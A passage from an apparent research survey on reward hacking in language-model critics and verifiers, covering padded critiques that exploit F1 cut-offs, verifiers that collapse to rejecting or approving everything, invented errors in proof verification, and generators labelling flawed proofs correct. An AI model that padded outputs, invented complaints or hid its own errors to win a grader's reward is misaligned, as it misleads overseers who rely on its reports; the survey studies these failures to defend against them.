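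The cut-off at 0.5 leaves some room for padding. If the human critique makes three points, a critic that matches all three can add five more without losing reward, since its F1 is then 6/11, or 0.55, which is still above the cut-off. A critic that is unsure which points the human made therefore has a reason to add a few guesses, although not the dozens that a reward for recall would encourage. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, the scoring prompt counts only that error, and a critic that matches it can add only one extra point and stay above the cut-off.

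A second gap depends on which arguments the scorer counts. The researchers wrote one version of the prompt that counts all arguments and another that counts only key arguments, the ones strong enough to justify the pick on their own. The key-argument version is less likely to reward nitpicks, because they match nothing. But it also leaves them out of the total that precision divides by, so the critic can include any number of them without lowering its precision.

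### Testing the scores on 49 critiques

The researchers chose this scoring method after testing it on only 49 cases sampled from HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the human critiques. They labelled each model-written critique by hand as correct or incorrect, then compared three automatic methods with their labels: asking a language model directly whether the critique was accurate, matching all its points with the human's, and matching only the core points.

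Similarity to the human critique, the measure they adopted, agreed with the hand labels in 42 of 49 cases (85.71%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%. Each case changes the figure by about two percentage points, so the test could show that a method was poor but could hardly separate two good ones. The test also covered only ordinary critiques. Reinforcement learning pushes the critic toward whatever the scorer overrates, so a scorer that is right about 86% of ordinary critiques may do much worse on those from a critic that has been exploiting it for a thousand steps.

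A test in which another model used the critiques gives better evidence that the method improved them. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two answers and a critique, and told it to edit only what the critique asked for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the edited answers were right 87.2% of the time with critiques from RM-NLHF and 82.3% with critiques from a critic trained on picks alone. On a set of maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. RM-NLHF chose the two answers in both conditions, so the difference comes from the critiques. An editing model can sometimes fix an answer despite a poor critique, but the strict instructions make that less likely.

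*EnGRICH*, the later work on human critiques, uses them as a source of criteria that can apply to other pairs, rather than comparing each critique only with what one person wrote about one pair. A separate model, the Meta-Critic, uses these criteria to reward parts of a critique and to guide the critic towards better critiques during training. This could credit a critic for a valid point that one writer omitted. But a model still judges whether a critique meets a criterion, so the critic can still exploit the scorer.

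### Explanations that cite eight features where three matter

When a language model scores the critiques, researchers can't easily tell how much of a rise in reward reflects better critiques. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every explanation. The paper's model explains decisions instead of criticising answers, but its reward has the same structure as the critic's.

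The decisions come from sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each case has ten features, including the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can try all of them and find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters then writes a few sentences explaining a decision, and the program extracts the features the model cites. The true score is an F1 between the cited features and those that matter, with penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

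The researchers trained copies of the model on this exact score and on weaker versions of it. One weaker reward, which they call sufficiency, asks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision when all the others vary. Anyone who cites everything passes this test. Another weaker reward is recall with no precision term, like the first reward in RM-NLHF. They tested each trained model on 96 cases governed by rules it had not seen:

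| Reward in training | Score by that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact F1 (average of two runs) | – | 0.871 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency (first run) | 0.940 | 0.667 |

With the two weaker rewards, the model ended up worse than it began but appeared nearly perfect. In one case, the rules had blocked an intern's attempt to email data to a public website. The model's explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. The sufficiency reward gave it the maximum score of 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. It would have passed RM-NLHF's cut-off of 0.5.

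In the recall-only run, the number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4 while the number of words fell from 70 to 60, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed the padding. Tracking length would have caught RM-NLHF's repeating critic, whose responses became excessively long. Repetition can't raise the score in this task, because the program records which features an explanation cites and ignores how often. That fits the idea that the repeating critic was exploiting how its scorer counted, but doesn't prove it.

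A reward for stating the right decision did little to improve the explanations. Every explanation soon stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 training steps all the explanations in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. The model's true score drifted down to 0.714.

When Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in different software, the sufficiency reward produced a lower true score than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations they tested for this difference, including numerical precision and how much of the model they trained, accounted for it. In the new software, the recall-only reward did more damage than the sufficiency reward, with true-score losses of 0.122 and 0.083 under matched conditions. They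 did not train any model larger than 4 billion parameters.

They recommend adding a precision term to rewards based on recall or sufficiency, but another of their results shows that F1 can still miss padding. They tested the trained models on decisions from five real access policies not used in training. The model that had learned to pad cited almost every relevant feature (recall 0.965) and tied for the lowest precision (0.702), yet it had the highest F1 of the six models tested, at 0.779. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, so the padding model was not clearly better, but its F1 did not reveal the padding. Three of the five policies have five features or fewer, which probably helps explain this, because a model that cites everything can't be wrong very often on them. A critique of an essay or a program can make many more irrelevant points, so F1 should penalise padding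 more there.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their rewards before training anything. They wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, partial and padded ones, and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The exact score never did, recall alone did 13% of the time, sufficiency did 21% of the time, and a reward for the right decision was no better than chance. A developer could test a critique reward the same way, by scoring a sound critique, a padded copy and a copy that makes one point ten times, and checking which scores highest.

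## Verifiers that learn to reject everything or approve everything

A verifier that judges one answer at a time, unlike a critic that must pick the better of two, can give every answer the same verdict, and a reward for correct verdicts does not always discourage this. Three research teams have trained verifiers that came to reject nearly every answer, and a fourth reports signs of a verifier that approved nearly everything.

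### Three wrong answers for every right one

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, built Mirror-Verifier to pick the best of several solutions to a maths problem. They trained a solver by reinforcement learning and saved the solutions it wrote during training. A small language model then critiqued these solutions with access to the reference solution, ending each critique with "True" or "False". The team first trained Mirror-Verifier to imitate the critiques with correct verdicts. It needed this step because its base model, from the Qwen2.5-Math series, almost never wrote a usable critique and sometimes repeated its instructions instead.

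Reinforcement learning then gave the verifier a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the answer key. In one experiment, about 75% of the solutions it judged were wrong, and it quickly shifted towards calling everything "False". When Yang and colleagues sampled right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, the problem went away, and both the reward and F1 rose gradually during training.

The average rewards show why the mix of answers matters:

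| Verifier | 75% of answers wrong | 50% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "False" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong answers correctly | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On the unbalanced data, the verifier that reads the solutions earns less than the one that ignores them. More generally, suppose a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones. It beats a constant "False" only if

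$$(1-w)\,a > w\,(1-b)$$

The left side is the reward the verifier gains by accepting right answers, and the right side is the reward it loses by accepting wrong ones. When half the answers are right, the condition becomes $a + b > 1$, which any verifier better than guessing meets. When 75% of the answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects 70% of the wrong ones would have to accept 90% of the right ones to do as well as rejecting everything.

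GRPO never makes this comparison directly, because it compares critiques of the same answer. The imbalance acts through the number of groups. Take a verifier that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones and says "True" with probability $p$ either way. Groups about wrong answers push it towards "False", and groups about right answers push it towards "True". The average push on its log-odds of saying "True" is

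$$(1-2w)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

At $w = 0.75$ the push is negative, so the verifier drifts towards "False". At $w = 0.5$ it is zero, and the verifier's direction depends on how well it can tell the two kinds apart. The push also shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, which makes a collapsed verifier hard to correct. Yang and colleagues drew 16 critiques of each answer. If a verifier says "True" only 1% of the time, about 85% of such groups are unanimous, and it learns nothing from them.

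*RL Tango* (2025) describes the same collapse in a system that trains a solver and a verifier in alternation. The solver got most problems wrong at first, so the verifier saw mostly wrong answers and, with ordinary GRPO, soon called everything incorrect. The researchers call this a "trivial but locally stable solution". The collapse also damaged the solver, which earned part of its reward from the verifier's judgement of each step.

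A fixed sampling ratio would suit this system poorly because the mix of right and wrong answers changes as the solver improves. The researchers instead multiply each advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers of that kind, and update the weights during training. This reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. With 75 wrong answers and 25 right ones, each right answer counts about 1.7 times as much as each wrong one, so the wrong answers together have about 1.7 times the weight of the right ones, down from three times. The verifier's F1 on its training data nevertheless rose steadily.

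### CoVerRL's baseline, which rejected nearly every solution

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without an answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to a maths problem, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. The same model then acts as the verifier, earning a reward for accepting solutions that reach the majority answer and for rejecting a solution that doesn't. When it rejects a solution, it tries to write a better one.

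For comparison, the team combined majority voting with PAG, a method from Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in which a model checks its own answer and revises it only if it finds an error. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way, the verifier came to reject nearly all answers, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from around 45% to almost zero. A verifier that rejects right answers sends them back for revision, where the model can make them wrong. The model's first attempts also broke down and did not recover, presumably because the same parameters write the solutions and judge them.

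Pan and colleagues think this happens because wrong solutions vary more than those that reach the majority answer, which tend to use similar reasoning. If eight solutions reach the majority answer through much the same algebra and eight others make eight different mistakes, the verifier trains on nearly the same acceptable example eight times but on eight distinct unacceptable ones. On their account, it overfits to the features of wrong answers and can no longer recognise right ones.

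This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately. CoVerRL avoided the collapse with two changes at once, using equal numbers of the two kinds of verification and replacing PPO with GRPO, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Another experiment suggests that variety matters less than the explanation implies. CoVerRL normally has the verifier judge up to eight different solutions with the majority answer. When the team used only one, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy after revision on a standard maths test fell from 71.9% to 71.1%. But that experiment still balanced the two kinds of verification, and it used a different model from the one that collapsed.

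The labels may have contributed too. Majority voting sometimes labels a wrong answer as right, and a verifier that finds the real error in such an answer gets no reward. Jiang and colleagues used an answer key instead, and they report that their verifier chose among several answers better than majority voting did, which a verifier that always gives the same verdict could not do. They also discuss "model collapse", but by that they mean a model whose second answer repeats its first.

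Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for balancing. GRPO's updates are stronger when the verifier's verdicts are more divided, so training concentrates on whichever kind of answer the verifier is less sure about. If it accepts nearly all right answers but also half of the wrong ones, the wrong answers dominate the update until its performance evens out. However, confident mistakes produce weak updates. A verifier that accepts 99% of wrong answers receives an update only a fifth as strong as one that accepts half of them. Balancing is therefore much better at keeping a verifier from settling on a single verdict than at correcting one that already has.

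Balancing also does not keep the critique from disappearing. Pan and colleagues ran CoVerRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with its extended reasoning turned off, and within 100 training steps the average response length fell from over 500 tokens to almost none. The model wrote only that the answer was correct or wrong, and its verdicts were less accurate than those of the model that kept reasoning.

### Soft-SVeRL, where the model grades its own answers

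The verifiers above were rewarded for matching a label. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model's own verdicts are the reward for its answers. Another model first turns each instruction into a checklist. For "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and avoid the word 'travel'", the checklist covers the number of bullets, the subject and the forbidden word. A verifier marks each item yes or no, and the reward is the share marked yes.

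When a separate model acts as the verifier, the answering model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier scores more highly. Dash and colleagues also tried using one model for both jobs. Let $s$ be the share of checklist items the answers really satisfy, $t$ the chance of a yes on a satisfied item and $f$ the chance of a yes on an unsatisfied one. The average reward is

$$R = s\,t + (1-s)\,f$$

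| What changed | $s$ | $t$ | $f$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Better answers | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| More lenient verifier | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Verifier that always says yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With shared parameters, one update can change all three quantities, and the reward is the same whether it rises through better answers or through leniency. Dash and colleagues call this gradient coupling. Once the verifier approves everything, every answer earns 1, and the reward no longer favors good answers over bad ones. They add that the verifier starts with the same habits as the writer, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the model produces most easily.

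Dash and colleagues started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Without any safeguard, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this "consistent with" an always-yes collapse, but they infer the collapse from the falling score and don't plot how often the verifier said yes.

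When a frozen copy of the starting model acted as the verifier, the trained model scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The frozen verifier's weak judgement was therefore enough to prevent improvement, but the score fell sharply only when training also changed the verifier. The two runs differ in length, so the frozen run isn't an exact control.

The remedy has several parts:

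- The verifier judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- The model also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels, and earns a reward for matching them.
- It trains on its own recent answers too, when its votes are fairly clear. With eight votes, six or more count as a yes label and three or fewer as a no, and the rest go unused.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on answers that fail at least one item.

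In principle, the known labels matter most, because a lenient verifier would also label its own recent answers leniently. If an answer satisfies two items and fails the third, the penalty also discourages the correct yes votes on the first two. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better, with IFEval reaching 75.56% at a weight of 0.1 and 74.77% at 0.5. Adding the model's recent answers to training raised the score to 76.27%, and going from three votes to eight raised it to 77.02%.

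These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the unprotected run declined over 400 steps, so they show an early gain but not that the safeguards would hold for 400 steps. The gain is also modest. Command R7B reached 82.41% in 200 steps with a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, as verifier.

### What sets the direction

A verifier that shares parameters with the generator can learn to reject everything or approve everything, depending on which verdicts are rewarded. CoVerRL's baseline and Soft-SVeRL each used one model to generate and verify answers, but the baseline came to reject everything, while Soft-SVeRL's model apparently came to approve everything. CoVerRL's baseline rewarded a verdict of "wrong" whenever the label was "wrong", so the verifier moved towards the verdict that training favoured. In Soft-SVeRL, a "yes" raised the model's reward for its own answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

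The model's starting habits may matter too. A verifier that always says "correct" is right exactly as often as the solver is, and before training, the two Qwen models that Pan and colleagues used came close to approving everything. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 24.6% of problems on one maths competition benchmark, and its verdicts were right 28.5% of the time. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 3.8% and 11.7%. The Llama model behind the collapsed baseline solved 4.6% of the problems on the harder benchmark before training, but its verdicts were right 55.8% of the time, so it must already have rejected at least half of its own answers. Pan and colleagues show the collapse only for the Llama model, so it is unclear whether a model that began by approving nearly everything would also have come to reject everything.

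Training on one-sided examples can bias a verifier even without any reward. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained by imitation only on counterexamples to false theorems. When asked whether true theorems were true, the starting model mostly declined to give a verdict, but the trained model called 70% of them false. In one case, it claimed to refute a true theorem about sequences of functions with a sequence that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome then corrected this bias, raising the share of true theorems the model recognised from 0.21 after imitation to 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the starting model.

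Rewarding one kind of success more than another, as happens with bug finders, can bias a verifier toward approving or rejecting. Rewarding successful revisions can have the same effect.

### Measures that hide a constant verdict

CoVerRL's baseline verifier rejected almost all wrong answers, so a team tracking only that rate would have thought it nearly perfect. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading on hard problems. After CoVerRL training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 9.8% of the problems on the harder competition benchmark at the first attempt. A verifier that rejected all its first answers would have been right about 90% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the trained verifier.

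F1 depends on which class counts as positive. When 75% of answers are wrong, a verifier that always answers "False" has an F1 of 0.86 for detecting wrong answers, while one that correctly judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong answers has an F1 of 0.78. For detecting right answers, the verifier that always answers "False" has an F1 of zero.

Even a measure of honesty can reward a verifier that rejects everything. Yang and colleagues score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and have it decline when its verifier rates the chosen answer too low. If the verifier rejected everything, the system would never answer and would score 0. That score would beat every system they tested on two of their five benchmarks, including Mirror-Verifier, whose smaller version scored −13.3 and −5.15 on those two (100 is perfect).

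Measuring recall separately on right and wrong answers distinguishes these cases. A verifier that always answers "False" has a recall of 1 on wrong answers and 0 on right ones, whatever the proportion of each, while the verifier in the first table has 0.7 on both. *RL Tango* uses the harmonic mean of the two recalls when it tests its verifier on a benchmark of flawed reasoning, so a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score zero.

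Dash and colleagues could have tested directly whether their verifier became lenient during the unprotected run by plotting its yes-rate separately for satisfied and unsatisfied items. When a verifier grades its own model's answers, this test needs labels from an outside source. They had such labels because a program could check every instruction in IFEval.

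## DeepSeekMath-V2: the right score for errors that are not there

Training a verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers can keep it from giving them all the same verdict, but doesn't make its reasons true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to judge mathematical proofs. An answer key doesn't help with a proof, because the reasoning itself has to be judged. Shao, Luo and colleagues note that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

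The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues it finds and ends with a score. A score of 1 means that the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means that its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or leaves out details, and 0 means that it has a fatal error or a critical gap. To make training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics, had a language model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. If the mathematician's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

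$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains two set phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

### Full reward for an invented gap

Suppose a mathematician gives a proof a score of 0 because its last step assumes what the proof should show. One analysis identifies that step, while another reports a gap in an earlier step that is complete. Both give the proof a score of 0, so both receive a reward of $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$, and GRPO does not favor either one.

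The reward doesn't favour invented issues over real ones, but it lets the verifier skip the search for real ones. If the verifier can guess from a proof's style that it is probably wrong, it can score the proof 0 and attach any plausible complaint. The same weakness let generative reward models earn rewards for correct picks with flawed critiques. It matters more here because DeepSeek's system also uses the analyses to revise proofs, so an invented error leads the revising model to try to repair a correct step.

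### Grading the verifier's reasons

Shao and colleagues call the flaw a "critical vulnerability" and respond with meta-verification, in which another model checks whether the issues in an analysis exist and justify its score. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained an initial verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians graded its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, describes what is wrong with the analysis and gives it a grade.
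4. They trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier term $1 - |s' - s|$. An analysis gets a grade of 0 if every issue it claims is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the issues are well-founded, or it claims none, it gets 1. That grade drops to 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't fit the issues it found. The analysis that claimed a nonexistent gap now earns $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, and the one that found the real error still earns 1.

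The grading rules penalise false claims but not missed errors. An analysis that finds nothing wrong gets a full grade even if the proof has obvious errors, because the score term is supposed to penalise that. But the score term penalises a missed error only if it changes the score, so naming one of five fatal errors is enough for full reward. The rules also do little to discourage more invented issues after the first. An analysis with one real issue and ten invented ones gets 0.5, the same as an analysis with one of each.

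Multiplying the terms also gives the verifier an incentive not to report minor errors. Suppose a mathematician scored a proof 0.5, and the verifier flags a possible minor error that is real with probability $q$. If it reports the error and scores the proof 0.5, its expected reward is $q$. If it reports nothing and scores the proof 1, its reward is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Reporting therefore gives a higher expected reward only if $q > 0.5$. If the mathematician scored the proof 0, reporting nothing and scoring it 1 earns no reward, so even a doubtful report is worth making.

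### Who checks the meta-verifier?

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs that Shao and colleagues held out for validation, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. If each analysis got a single grade, between 15% and 30% of analyses fell short of a full grade when the average was 0.85, and between 4% and 8% did when it was 0.96.

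The meta-verifier that gave those grades also supplied the training reward, so the grades should rise whether the verifier's analyses improve or it learns what the meta-verifier overlooks. The unchanged score accuracy rules out the shortcut of approving more flawed proofs to avoid having claims to defend, but the verifier could still invent issues that the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians had already graded analyses to train the meta-verifier, and having them grade a new sample from before and after the change would have shown which explanation was right.

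The paper also gives no rate of invented issues, before or after the score-only training, so it doesn't show whether that training made them more common.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) uses the same three-part reward and states that verifiers invent issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. But the passage with these figures doesn't give the number of analyses, who judged them, or whether the percentages count issues or whole analyses. If the meta-verifier that filtered out the invented issues was also the judge, the rate was almost certain to fall. Without these details, the figures can't show how well meta-verification works.

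The meta-verifier's training has the flaw it was meant to correct in the verifier. Its reward is also a format check multiplied by how close its score is to an expert's, so it can be rewarded for giving a bad analysis the right score for an invented reason. This does less harm than in the verifier, because only the meta-verifier's score enters the verifier's reward and nobody uses its reasons to repair a proof. But a meta-verifier that relies on superficial signs may fail when the verifier's writing changes, as MetaRM did when its developers stopped updating it.

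Shao and colleagues justify stopping at one extra level by arguing that checking a claimed issue is easier than finding one and takes fewer examples to learn. They also have some evidence from outside training. Mathematicians graded the finished system's competition proofs and gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On problems it failed to solve fully, the model typically identified the genuine issues in its own proofs. These results are encouraging, but they cover few problems and don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

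### Paying a model to admit its errors

DeepSeek also used the verifier's score to reward the generator, a model that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore had the generator follow each proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

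$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification grade for the self-analysis. These are the rewards for some typical responses:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores it 1, reports no issues | 1.00 |
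| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5, names the real error | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 1, reports no issues | 0.50 |
| 0 | Scores it 0, names the real error | 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores it 1, reports no issues | 0.00 |

Admitting a fatal error earns 0.24 more than hiding it, but repairing the proof earns far more than admitting the error. GRPO can still learn from the self-analyses when every proof in a group scores 0, because the honest responses earn more than the others. The incentive to admit errors is weaker for nearly correct proofs, where hiding a minor error lowers the reward by only 0.12.

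This reward measures agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns full reward for missing it too and loses some for reporting it. The generator started from a copy of the verifier, which makes shared oversights more likely. In a test on 31 olympiad problems, the proofs with the best self-assigned scores did much better than the average attempt, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

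### Labels by majority vote

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and its proofs took mathematicians longer to score. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring as follows:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the system runs $m$ meta-verifications and accepts the analysis if a majority confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them were accepted, that score becomes the proof's label.
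4. If no analysis found a legitimate issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

Voting works well against random mistakes. If a meta-verification has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming an invented gap, a majority of five independent meta-verifications will confirm it only about 6% of the time. But if the gap is plausible enough that each one has a 70% chance of confirming it, a majority will do so about 84% of the time. Requiring several accepted analyses helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

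Flawed proofs can also get a label of 1. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, all eight analyses will miss it 43% of the time, while 64 analyses will almost never all miss it. More analyses don't help with an error that the verifier can't recognise, and the wrong label then trains the next verifier to accept that error.

These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels aligned well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

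### Comparing each analysis with an expert's notes

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge whether a claimed issue is real without an expert's notes on the proof. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, makes this easier by giving the meta-verifier such notes. They identify the step with the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and the reasons. A claimed issue counts as correct only if it points to the same step for substantially the same reason. With these notes, the meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

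One proof in the benchmark tries to show that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. Step 9 contains a fatal error, because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 contains a minor slip in a sign convention. The table compares three rewards for different analyses of this proof, assuming that an expert would score it 0 on DeepSeek's scale and that each meta-verifier applies its rules correctly:

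| Analysis that rejects the proof | Score only | DeepSeek's meta-verification | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds steps 9 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds step 9 only | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Finds step 9 and invents an error in step 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Finds step 5 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invents an error in step 3 and finds nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Kong and colleagues reward completeness, which DeepSeek's rules do not, but they are more lenient towards invented errors. Under their scheme, a verifier that rejects a bad proof for an entirely false reason still earns half the maximum.

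They trained one verifier with this reward and another with a reward for the verdict alone, both starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and accepted 65.5% of valid ones. The verifier also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. Unlike in DeepSeek's experiment, rewarding reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too. The gain on invalid proofs is fewer than five proofs, though, so a larger test could change the result.

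The benchmark also gives an idea of how often strong models reject bad proofs for poor reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when the meta-verifier also graded its reasons. Its correct rejections therefore averaged about 0.75 each. That could mean that every rejection identified the fatal error but missed something minor, or that up to half cited the wrong error. The average can't distinguish these cases, so the number of rejections at each score level would be more useful to anyone worried about invented errors.

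### Proofs that every model accepts

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, borrowing heavily from DeepSeek. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. They kept DeepSeek's reward for proofs but dropped its reward for honest self-analysis, setting the weights to 1 and 0. Instead, they taught meta-verification by imitation. Of the 414,890 examples they used to fine-tune one version of the model, 52,016 showed how to judge a self-assessment or a verifier's analysis.

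During the competition, the system accepted a proof only if two versions of the model each gave it full marks in all eight of their judgements. Moshkov and colleagues later audited this rule on 300 proofs from 30 other problems, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. The system had accepted 25 of the proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One lost a point for a minor formality. The other got 0, because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times and given it full marks every time, so no voting rule over those 24 judgements could have caught the error.

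Models from other companies caught it in the audit, but they were less successful at the IMO. The internal verifier and the jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, about two more than the official score. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the human graders gave the system one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a "shared blind spot in model-based verification". It is small, but it shows that agreement between different companies' models can't replace a human grader.

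The rule was strict because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a rejected correct proof usually stays in the pool for further work. In the audit, the rule accepted 1.1% of the proofs the jury judged incorrect and rejected 81.3% of those the jury judged correct.

### When a false alarm costs more

False rejections matter more when valid solutions are rare and people review whatever passes the verifier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, for example to 5%, and aims to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

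Their method, OSVerify, has one model search the solution for possible errors, both as a whole and in smaller parts. A validator then judges each claimed error many times as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if any claimed error gets enough votes for "substantial", so one wrongly confirmed error is enough to reject a valid solution. If the search claims ten errors in a valid solution and the system has a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each, it rejects the solution almost 10% of the time, twice the limit.

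Nie and colleagues trained the validator with GRPO on individual claimed errors. It earned 1 for correctly deciding whether the error was substantial and 0 otherwise, so both kinds of mistake earned the same reward. The preference for avoiding false alarms comes from the number of votes needed to reject, which they set to stay within the limit.

The training labels could easily have repeated DeepSeek's original flaw, because a complaint about an invalid solution isn't necessarily right, whereas any complaint about a valid one is a false alarm or a minor point. Nie and colleagues gave a copy of the untrained validator the reference solution and kept a complaint as a real error only if at least three of five judgements called it substantial. When they instead trusted every complaint about an invalid solution, the trained validator did worse. On problems from the Putnam, an American university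 competition, the share of invalid solutions it rejected fell from 89.6% to 84.8% at the 5% limit. The losses on two other benchmarks were 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points.

On the Putnam set, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions before its validator was trained, compared with 38.4% for a vote over 16 judgments of each whole solution by the same model. Both figures are inflated because the researchers chose the voting thresholds on the same solutions they tested. With a threshold chosen on separate solutions, OSVerify with the untrained validator rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

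Nie and colleagues also tested meta-verification's assumption that a specific claim is easier to check than a whole solution. On research-level problems, they measured how reliably gpt-oss-120b ranks bad cases above good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging claimed errors. This supports DeepSeek's reasoning, but people labelled the solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which claimed errors were real. Some of the gain could therefore come from agreement between two OpenAI models.

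Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. These confirmations came from people outside the training loop, unlike the grades in DeepSeek's experiment. Estimating the false alarm rate would also require counting the complaints that the experts dismissed.

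## Bug finders that stop looking or call every program buggy

Running a program can confirm a claimed bug, but no test can confirm that a program is correct, so a reward for the verdict "correct" has to be given without confirming that the verdict is right. *Honesty Is a Race* examines how the size of that reward determines whether a critic keeps looking for bugs, stops looking, or calls nearly every program buggy.

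The critic in its code experiments reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do. The critic answers either CORRECT, or BUGGY with a counterexample, which is a single call to the function. A checker runs the call on the function and on a reference solution. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs normally and the function returns something different, crashes or takes too long. In one example, the function should return a given term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the common difference by `n - 2` instead of `n - 1`. On the call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, the reference returns 9 and the function returns 7, so the checker accepts the counterexample.

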